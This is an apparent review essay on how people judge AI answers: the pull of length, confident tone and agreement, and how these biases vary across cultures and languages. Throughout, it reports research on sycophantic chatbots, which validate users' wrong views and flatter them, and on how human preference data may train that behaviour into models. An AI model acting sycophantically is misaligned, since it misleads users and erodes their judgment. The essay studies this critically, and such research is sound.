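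The effect of length was also inconsistent. Women rated long explanations 0.41 points higher than short ones, while men rated them about the same, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they analysed the four findings separately, length had a significant effect for only one. The researchers also cite a 2015 study by Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings but irrelevant social psychology did not. Extra words may therefore need to sound scientific to raise ratings much. In a second experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, participants chose the more satisfying of two short explanations or called them equal. They picked the good explanation 64% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, and 52% of the time when only the bad one did.

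These methods can overstate the effect of length if the longer version adds a helpful detail, or understate it if clumsy padding makes the text worse. To address both problems, a developer could compare a short answer with two longer ones of equal length, one that adds useful information and one that adds only padding. Suppose the informative version beats the short one 65% of the time and the padded version beats it 56% of the time. In log-odds, these advantages are 0.62 and 0.24, so about 0.38 of the informative version's 0.62 comes from the information and the rest from length. The developer could check that the padding is empty by testing a separate group on the subject after each person reads either the short or the padded answer. If it is empty, the two sets of scores should be about equal.

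### Longer explanations from language models

The most direct evidence about AI answers comes from an experiment that kept the answer the same and varied the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers. The questions were either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

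The researchers had the models explain their answers at three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Each length came in three tones, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Different participants saw the same question with different explanations, so hard questions were not concentrated in one length.

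Participants trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. The data were 25 times more likely if trust differed between long and short explanations than if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations compared with those without reasons, the Bayes factor was over 100.

Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if the two conditions did not really differ as if they did.

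This meets the test for a bias rather than just a preference, because participants were asked whether the answer was correct, and longer explanations raised their estimates without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and relied on cues such as length.

But participants may have read every word and found the reasons convincing. Most were not experts, and when they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The gap between short explanations and none is especially hard to attribute to length, because only the short explanations contain any reasoning. Comparing long and short explanations is a better test of length, but the long ones probably also contained more reasons. A condition with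 empty padding would have helped separate the two effects. In either case, participants found wrong answers more credible when the model wrote more about them.

### When a short answer wins

Extra information is often useful. A user who wants to understand why water boils at a lower temperature in Denver needs more than a sentence, and a longer answer is more likely to cover what a particular reader was missing. But each added claim could be wrong. If every claim has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with two claims has a 90% chance of being entirely correct, and one with 12 claims has only a 54% chance. A rater who takes detail as a sign of accuracy can therefore prefer the answer that is more likely to contain an error, even when most of the detail is true.

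If the user asks only for the boiling point in Denver, "about 95°C" is a complete answer, and anything more takes extra time to read. The longest of Steyvers and colleagues' reasoned explanations was 115 words and the shortest was 24. At 240 words a minute, the longest takes about 23 seconds more to read. That is trivial for one question but adds up over a day of questions.

The effort of reading a long answer does not always lower its rating, however. An annotator with many comparisons to get through may dislike long answers, or may skim them. A skimmer avoids most of that effort but still sees the length, and Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that length impresses skimmers most. Careful readers are more likely to favour a short answer, particularly if the longer one pads out a good argument with poor ones. The students who expected to sit the exam were less persuaded by nine weak arguments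 than by three.

### Is the preference for length as well grounded?

Psychological research supports a general preference for verbosity less strongly than a preference for confidence or agreement. There is a good explanation of why listeners should follow confident speakers when both want the same outcome, and in experiments, advisers' confidence persuaded people whether or not the advice was accurate. For agreement, Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.36. In Weisberg and colleagues' experiment, padding had a third of that effect overall and none among men. Studies that varied the number of arguments had conflicting results. These effect sizes come from very different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

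The experiment with language models varied both length and confidence, so it allows a closer comparison between them. Each step from an unsure tone to a sure one produced a Bayes factor above 100 in all three versions. The factor for long against short explanations was 25 even with the three versions combined, which suggests that length had the smaller effect.

Length also seems to matter mostly because of what people infer from it. A confident tone implies that the answer is accurate, and agreement implies that the rater's own belief is correct, but length has no such meaning by itself. Whether length helps an answer should therefore depend heavily on the question, what the extra words contain and who reads them.

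## Do people show these tendencies when they judge AI answers?

People who talk to a chatbot that agrees with them usually enjoy it more, trust it more and are more eager to use it again than people whose chatbot challenges them. But they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already offer, and in some experiments extra agreement lowered their opinion of the chatbot. People also find AI answers more credible when they sound confident, but there is less evidence about whether people would choose a more assertive chatbot.

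### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that object

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model. They left one unchanged, told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement, and told the other two to support the user's views, one gently and the other almost without limit. In one study, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback.

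Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the objective version was the most accurate. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Participants never saw those answers, and their own conversations gave them little chance to notice that the objective version was more reliable, so their ratings don't show that they preferred falsehoods.

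A Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), describes a similar result from Hall and Hart in October 2026. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that challenged it or an ordinary one. People liked the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and engagement. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies.

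Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to measure how an AI's endorsement of people's behaviour affects their ratings of the AI and their view of themselves. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whose behaviour a Reddit forum had condemned, and read a reply that either defended or criticised that behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement in points on seven-point scales.

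| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, AI or human adviser | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
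| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

For the live chat, the published confidence intervals imply an effect size (d) of about 0.3 for response quality and about 0.6 for participants' belief that they were in the right. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would see a modest preference and miss a larger change in how users judged their own conduct. The experiments also tested tone and perceived authorship separately from endorsement. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict. Participants rated the same reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but endorsement affected their judgment of the conflict about as much as when they thought a person had written it.

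Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found the same preference in conversations about politics. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and more often chose to interact with them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans in the first experiment talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about cats and dogs. In the second, participants talked to GPT-5 about abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third added models from Anthropic and Google.

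The effects on people's opinions were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

Cheng's and Rathje's groups both compared an agreeing chatbot with one that opposed the user, so their participants may have disliked opposition without particularly liking agreement. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, and note that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by using a second AI model to strip validating language from their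 neutral chatbot's replies.

Their participants still favoured agreement. In one study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, and the published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. If those ratios held in a two-way choice, people would prefer the sycophantic chatbot to either of the others by more than two to one. That corresponds to a b of roughly 0.8 to 1 in the choice model, about three times the weight of 0.3 in the pasta example. People might have chosen differently, however, if the researchers had asked them to pick the most accurate adviser.

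The preference also lasted beyond a first conversation. In another of the studies, 1,364 people either talked to one of these chatbots 12 times over three weeks or had no AI conversations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood throughout than users of the neutral one, and that feeling grew with time. They also found the conversations more helpful, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their social life (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

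### How much agreement do people want?

An experiment by two economists suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and shares. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for a few minutes. Even the ordinary chatbot favoured the participant's leaning, which 62% of its points supported. For a more sycophantic version, the share was 77%.

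Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that was weaker (p < 0.10). Their answers about using it again had real consequences, because the researchers acted on a few participants' answers in a later conversation. Although people found the more sycophantic version less useful, it made them surer of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did.

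The ordinary chatbot also narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, participants also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that it gave them useful information as well as agreement.

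This result and the earlier ones can all be true if people like agreement up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Hall and Hart's ordinary chatbot worked much like their affirming one, and Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot matched leading commercial models in its endorsement rates. One team's sycophantic chatbot may therefore behave much like another team's ordinary one.

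*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had participants read AI replies about conflicts at work and in private life, at five levels of validation labelled critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell for the two most flattering levels. In most conditions, people also found those replies less warm. The test statistics imply that the level of validation explained only about 3% of the variation in trust, so individual ratings varied widely around the average.

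The choice model can represent such a curve if we replace the term b·x with b·x − c·x². If we number the five levels from 0 to 4 and set b to 1 and c to 0.25, the levels are worth 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.

| Comparison | Share choosing the more agreeable reply |
|---|---|
| Affirmative against critical | 73% |
| Sycophantic against neutral | 50% |
| Hyper-sycophantic against affirmative | 27% |

These weights are invented, but they show how three careful experimenters could study the same people and one could report that they prefer agreement, another that they are indifferent to it, and the third that they dislike it.

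Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern only loosely. They found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the ordinary version and either sycophantic version. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so a difference between two versions would have needed a d of about 0.4 to be significant. They could therefore have missed a noticeable difference in popularity, in either direction, between their most sycophantic version and the ordinary one.

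### Tasks, visible errors and personal stakes

The comparison doesn't explain everything, because people also want different things from different conversations. Someone upset about a quarrel may mainly want sympathy, whereas many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn a bonus for a good decision. In Hart and colleagues' review of selective reading, the preference for supporting information reversed when opposing information was more useful for the task. Something similar could explain why extra sycophancy lowered the usefulness ratings of the economists' chatbot. Ratings also depend on the question asked. Users would favor Hall and Hart's affirming chatbot if a developer asked which one they wanted to use again, but the challenging one if asked which had taught them more.

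Sycophancy may also lose its appeal when people can catch the mistakes it causes. In 2024 María Victoria Carro had people answer factual questions with the help of either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. People with the sycophantic version reported trusting it less, and they relied on it less once a compulsory period of use ended. They could check its answers to factual questions, which is hardly possible with a judgment such as whether someone was right to skip a friend's wedding. But Carro's sycophantic version was unusually agreeable, so a dislike of excessive agreement could explain her result even if nobody checked the answers.

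Users' accounts give some support to the idea that noticing sycophancy damages trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions and found that about 1.3% described such a loss of trust in ChatGPT. Some users said its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. People who post about a problem have usually noticed it, so these comments don't show how many other users were content.

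People can miss a chatbot's mistakes even on factual tasks. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell that the chatbot has merely repeated their wrong one.

Personal stakes may well explain the strong preference in conversations about relationships and politics. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings only moments earlier, and few people feel attached to an opinion about a savings decision they have just read about. Hart and colleagues found that the preference for supporting information was about twice as strong on issues that touched personal values.

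However, Cheng and colleagues' results are a reason not to put too much weight on this. Endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points when people imagined someone else's conflict as their own, but by only 0.46 when they discussed a real one. If personal stakes were the main cause, the real conflict should have produced the larger effect. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose imagined conflicts in which the main character was clearly at fault, while people's real conflicts were more varied. Participants in the imagined conflicts also rated the reply from that character's point of view, not as outsiders.

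Therefore, no study has yet directly tested Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users favour sycophancy more than annotators do. Researchers could test it by asking outsiders to rate the live-chat conversations on the same scales the participants used.

### Do people enjoy agreement or trust it?

People might prefer an agreeing chatbot because agreement is pleasant or because they take it as a sign of reliability. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment helps separate these explanations. Some of their chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. Participants' enjoyment of the conversation depended on validation, while how extreme their attitudes became depended on the one-sided facts. Because the researchers randomly varied both features, this is good evidence that people enjoy validation itself, even without new reasons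 for their opinion.

People also misplaced their trust in a way that pleasure alone doesn't obviously explain. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. A person who thinks their own opinion is probably correct would make this mistake if they never considered that the chatbot might just be repeating it. Cheng and colleagues' participants also often described sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, and those who found their adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement.

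A person might also call the chatbot unbiased just because they enjoyed the conversation. A better test would have people read an agreeable and a disagreeable reply addressed to someone else, then ask them about bias, so that their own pleasure or discomfort wouldn't influence the answer.

When Ibrahim and colleagues had people choose among three chatbots, people's reasons had more to do with comfort than with accuracy. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it had understood them best, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. In the three-week study, feeling understood accounted statistically for 59% of the shift towards seeking advice from the sycophantic chatbot, whereas greater certainty did not explain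 the shift. The link with feeling understood is a correlation, because the researchers varied the chatbot and not the feeling, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been quicker to say it understood them.

If people rely on agreement because they assume the source is honest, a warning should reduce their trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = −0.18), its perceived objectivity (−0.11) and participants' willingness to return (−0.15). It had no significant effect on how understood and validated people felt. This is roughly what we would expect if trust comes partly from an assumption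 that information can correct, and the feeling of support comes from something else.

The researchers conclude that the warning banner changed perceptions of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title suggests. Participants who saw the banner were slightly less convinced that they were in the right (d = −0.08). The confidence interval, from −0.19 to 0.03, includes both zero and an effect as large as the drop in perceived objectivity. Because the banner had only small effects on trust, any resulting change in people's view of the conflict would have been hard to detect.

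The effect of praise is harder to assess, because most of these chatbots agreed with people and complimented them in the same conversation. Fogg and Nass had shown that people rate a computer more highly when it praises them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2026 experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars found that agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own data, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor than flattery of how far a conversation moved people's decisions. The evidence that compliments alone lead people to vote for modern chatbots is therefore weaker than the evidence that agreement does.

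### Agreement and doubt in preference data

Before these experiments, researchers mostly looked for the same tendencies in the records of raters' choices that developers use to train models. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which features of an answer predicted whether raters would choose it, and found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also had people compare truthful and sycophantic answers about common misconceptions, and people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer. Fortune (2026) quotes their conclusion that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses".

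These data record actual choices, so they are more relevant to training than a question about satisfaction. But a statistical link between agreeing with the user and being chosen can't show why raters chose as they did, or whether the user was right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at invalid moral and interpersonal claims, raters favoured agreement in one dataset but not in another.

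The comparison between sycophantic and truthful answers is stronger evidence of a bias, because the researchers knew which answer was wrong. But it doesn't show whether raters chose the sycophantic answer because they liked the agreement or because they believed the claim. Asking each rater beforehand whether they held the misconception would have helped distinguish the two, since a rater who knew the truth and still chose the sycophantic answer would have chosen it for something other than accuracy.

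In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined datasets that developers use to train reward models and found that raters tended to disfavour text that expressed doubt. This is what the confidence heuristic predicts, but here too the pattern comes from existing choices and could have other explanations. Models may hedge more on questions where they have little to offer, which would often make hedged answers worse. Raters might also dislike hedges for taking up space without adding information.

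### Assertive and hedged answers

Experiments that change an answer's tone give better evidence about the effect of confidence. In experiments by Hosking's and Steyvers's groups, a more confident tone made AI answers seem more accurate. Neither group asked people to choose a chatbot for future use, and a person could believe an assertive answer but prefer a more careful chatbot in the long run.

In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's mistakes, though they still followed some.

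The participants relied less on a source that sounded unsure, as the confidence heuristic predicts. Whether that helps depends on how well the hedges track mistakes. Suppose a chatbot hedges half its answers and is right 50% of the time when it hedges and 80% of the time when it sounds sure. A user who would be right 60% of the time alone gets 65% right by following every answer, and 70% by following only the confident answers and using their own judgment for the rest. If the chatbot had the same overall accuracy but hedged at random, following only the confident answers would lower the user's score from 65% to 62.5%.

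Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked human advisers down for saying they were unsure, but not for calling an event uncertain. An AI may therefore keep more of the reader's trust by calling the subject uncertain than by saying that it is unsure, but this wording may also do less to stop the reader from following a mistake.

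Ratings can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to judge hedges. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study made better decisions with a system they had less confidence in. If a developer had asked them only how much they trusted it, the more useful version would have scored lower. Hall and Hart found a similar pattern with agreement, as people felt that they learned more from the chatbot they liked less.

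These experiments show that tone can change what people believe, but not why. People may presume that an AI model is well calibrated, as they do with a human witness, or they may notice fewer problems in fluent, decisive text. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by first showing some participants a series of answers in which the chatbot was confidently wrong. If those participants stopped giving extra weight to its confidence, that would support the first explanation. If they still missed more errors in assertive text despite knowing its record, the cause would be how they read.

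## Do the tendencies hold across cultures and languages?

Much of the evidence on how people judge AI answers comes from the United States, where Steyvers's, Cheng's and Conlon's groups recruited their participants. Repetition also makes claims seem truer in India and the Philippines, and people often rely on confident AI answers in French, German and Japanese as well as English. But people's preference for political news that matches their views is strong in the United States and almost absent in Japan.

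### What can differ between cultures

A tendency can differ between populations in whether it exists, how strong it is and which words or manners trigger it. In the choice model, b is zero for a population without the tendency and small for one with a weak tendency. Triggers affect x, the amount of the cue that raters perceive in an answer.

Suppose English-speaking and Japanese-speaking raters both have a b of 0.3 for confidence. English speakers hear "I think" as two units less confident than "definitely", while Japanese speakers, who are used to polite hedging, hear a difference of only half a unit between the equivalent phrases. If the answers are otherwise equally good, English speakers will choose the confident one 65% of the time and Japanese speakers 54%. A researcher who translated the answers word for word would conclude that the Japanese raters were less biased, although both groups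 respond to perceived confidence in the same way.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking native speakers how confident each phrase sounds, then comparing phrases that sound equally confident. They need to do the same for respect and warmth, since a remark that sounds friendly in one country may seem intrusive in another.

Small studies can also miss real differences. Suppose that in each of two countries, 100 people rate a confident answer and another 100 rate a hesitant one. The measured effect of confidence would have to differ between the countries by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 in one country and zero in the other, the study would usually miss the difference. To show that two countries are alike, researchers need enough participants to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

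### Repetition in India and the Philippines

Almost all research on the illusory truth effect is Western. Of the articles in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, 49 came from Europe, 47 from North America, three from Oceania and one each from Asia and South America. Their average of 0.37 is therefore mostly an estimate for Europeans and North Americans.

Psychologists often describe people in non-Western cultures as more holistic thinkers, who pay more attention to context and to how things are related. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, suggested that repetition might therefore influence them less. They tested this with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, using 48 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. About half the participants first rated how interesting 16 of the headlines were.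 After an unrelated task, they rated the accuracy of all 48.

Repetition made false headlines seem more accurate in India and the Philippines when participants had first judged how interesting the headlines were. These participants were about 4% more likely in India, and 7% more likely in the Philippines, to rate a false headline as true if they had already seen it. True headlines gained about as much. Repetition did not make false headlines seem truer to participants who had judged accuracy at the first reading. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mostly Western research, so the effect seems to depend on the same conditions in these two countries as in the West.

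It is harder to tell whether the effect is equally strong across cultures. Lin and colleagues had no Western comparison group, and they reported the effect in points on their own rating scale, which can't be compared directly with Ye and colleagues' standardised figure of 0.17 for headlines. The effect also varied within each country. It was weaker among higher-income Indians and among Filipinos more inclined to think analytically, although the researchers had not planned those tests in advance. Two national samples could therefore differ just because one included more wealthy people.

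Other sources of ease are harder to study across languages. Rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes" don't rhyme in most translations, so a researcher would have to start with rhyming sayings in each language. Colour contrast is easier to reproduce, but its effect on perceived truth is doubtful even in the populations first studied.

### Confident people in different countries

Cross-national research on confidence has mostly examined speakers or partners, not people choosing an adviser. In the 1990s, J. Frank Yates and colleagues found that Chinese participants were more overconfident than Americans about their answers to general-knowledge questions, contrary to the stereotype that East Asians are modest about what they know. This implies that the same stated confidence was a weaker sign of accuracy among the Chinese participants. It would make sense for listeners to allow for this, but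 the studies did not measure whether they do.

In *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) studied pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China who made visual judgments together. In all three countries, participants gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, even when one partner was clearly better at the task. They still did so when the researchers told them how much their abilities differed, or paid them for joint accuracy.

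Equal weighting can make a pair less accurate than its better member. Suppose one partner is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, independently, on questions with two possible answers. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will be right 70% of the time.

Neither Yates's nor Mahmoodi's work directly tests whether people prefer confident advisers. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see. People could therefore rely on confidence and still treat unequal partners as equals. This could explain why equal weighting seems to conflict with Pulford and colleagues' finding that better-informed partners usually prevail.

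### Confident AI answers in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people respond to confident and hedged AI answers in different languages. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. Below each question was only the start of an AI model's reply, such as "I think it's", so participants had little except its tone to guide them when choosing whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

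The researchers also measured how often models were wrong when they sounded sure, using multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows their results for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answer was wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

The reliance figures reflect differences between participants as well as between languages, because the English figure is an average over all three groups. When Rathi and colleagues compared the same people's choices in both languages, French speakers treated confident and hedged phrases in French roughly as they did in English. The gap between 55% and 66% is therefore probably mostly due to the French speakers being more cautious in both languages. German speakers, however, relied less on confident phrases in German than in English.

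Japanese speakers relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones whether the answer sounded sure, fairly sure or unsure. This does not necessarily mean the confidence heuristic is stronger in Japanese, because the gap in reliance between confident and hedged answers may be no wider than in English.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that people take hedges less seriously in Japanese because they expect them. When they prompted GPT-4o to say how sure it was, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. The listeners seem to have discounted this hedging, so it may not make Japanese users more careful.

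The researchers had tried to match the phrases by having three people per language rate how certain each sounded. Japanese raters classed the weak phrases as weak, yet participants relied on them more than on weak phrases in English. This may be because the researchers picked raters whose scores agreed with their own in a trial round. Those raters may have read the phrases more literally than people do in conversation.

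Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rows of the table to estimate how often people would rely on a confident answer that was wrong. They got 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates assume that people are as likely to rely on a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right, and that error rates on exam questions carry over to geography trivia. They also leave out hedged answers, which were the majority in Japanese.

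The study is good evidence that people often rely on confident AI answers in several languages, but weaker evidence on how much that reliance differs between languages. Participants spoke advanced English, so some may have brought English habits to their other language. People who speak only Japanese might differ more from people who speak only English than these results show. The researchers also left Mandarin out of this part of the study because the models almost never hedged in it.

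### Agreement, contradiction and conformity

For agreement, the clearest difference between countries comes from a 2024 study of news reading by Tetsuro Kobayashi, Zhifan Zhang and Ling Liu, described in *Partisan news habits strikingly more common in the United States* (Dolan, 2024). Over 600 people in each of the United States, Japan and Hong Kong spent 90 seconds on a mock news website. Four of its eight headlines were about the country's or territory's leader (Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe or Carrie Lam), two favourable and two unfavourable. Americans strongly preferred stories that matched their opinion of Trump. People in Hong Kong had a modest preference of the same kind, and people in Japan had almost none.

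The Japanese result suggests that any preference there was small. If most of the 600 or so participants opened a political story, the study could probably have detected a preference a third as large as the average of 0.36 in Hart and colleagues' review. Kobayashi had expected to find some preference in Japan, because Abe divided opinion more than most Japanese leaders.

A second study linked part of the gap between countries to affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Polarization was highest in the United States and lowest in Japan. Neither trust in the media nor tolerance of contradiction explained the gap, and much of it remained unexplained. Kobayashi argues in Waseda University's *Understanding Causes of Echo Chambers* (2024) that a country's media and politics play a critical part, and that the preference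 is not just a natural human tendency.

If Kobayashi is right, the Japanese result may not extend beyond politics. A Japanese user with a mistaken belief about boiling water might dislike a correction as much as an American would. The preference could also grow in Japan if its politics became more hostile.

Work by Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett in 1999 made tolerance of contradiction a plausible explanation. They argued that Chinese people tend to look for some truth on both sides of a contradiction, while Americans try to decide which side is right. In one experiment, people read pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. Americans became more convinced of the more plausible finding, while Chinese participants found both moderately believable. If this were a general difference, Chinese raters might be less inclined to mark down an answer that contradicts them.

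Later researchers questioned the evidence. Peng and Nisbett had also found that Chinese participants liked proverbs containing contradictions more than Americans did. In 2006 Michael Friedman and colleagues argued that the proverbs also differed in how poetic they sounded, which could account for the preference. In 2015 Hugo Mercier and colleagues re-examined two of the original experiments, added a new one, and found that Eastern and Western participants behaved similarly.

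Broad labels such as "collectivist" are also an unreliable guide to bias. The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others would make the same choice as oneself. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* found a stronger effect among Koreans than among European Americans, although psychologists had expected it to be weaker in collectivist cultures, which emphasise the group over the individual. A rater who thinks everyone shares their view has more reason to assume that an answer contradicting it is wrong.

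In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries in which people judged the length of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Participants conformed to the group more often in collectivist countries. This doesn't necessarily mean that people there like sycophancy more, because a sycophantic chatbot conforms to the user, not the other way round. A user who conforms easily might be quicker to accept a chatbot's correction.

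### Sycophantic and friendly chatbots

Recent work on sycophancy in different languages has mostly tested models, not the people who rate them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) reports that all six models it tested were more sycophantic in languages with little or no training data than in widely used ones. Mistral 7B's rate was 29 percentage points higher in languages absent from its training. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) had four models choose between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies to 50 matched pairs of Hindi and English prompts. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also involved no human participants.

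These studies matter to users because a Hindi speaker may receive more flattery than an English speaker from the same chatbot. But the studies measure how much chatbots agree with users, not how much agreement users want. A chatbot could be more sycophantic in a language because developers trained it less thoroughly in that language, even if people who speak it dislike sycophancy.

Two experiments compared how people in different countries react to a chatbot's manner. *CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant differences between people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria in how they reacted when a chatbot behaved like a companion. In the combined data, the chatbot's claims about its relationship with the user lowered ratings of trust and likeability, as did behaviour the researchers classed as invalidation. But average ratings differed between countries and were highest in Nigeria.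 A developer who looked only at the scores of one companion-like chatbot might conclude that Nigerians particularly liked its manner, when they rated chatbots more highly in general.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some got a warm chatbot that asked friendly follow-up questions, some got one with a human name, an informal tone and a varying reply speed, and others got one with both sets of features or neither. Participants then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real stakes.

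Overall, people trusted the most humanlike version no more than the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). A further test found that any difference was probably smaller than d = 0.20, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone that humanlike features had little or no average effect on trust.

The average may hide opposite effects. Brazilians who talked to humanlike versions of the chatbot said they trusted AI more and were keener to use it again. Japanese participants reported the opposite after using the version that had a name and an informal tone but not the extra warmth, so this isn't evidence that Japanese users dislike a warm chatbot.

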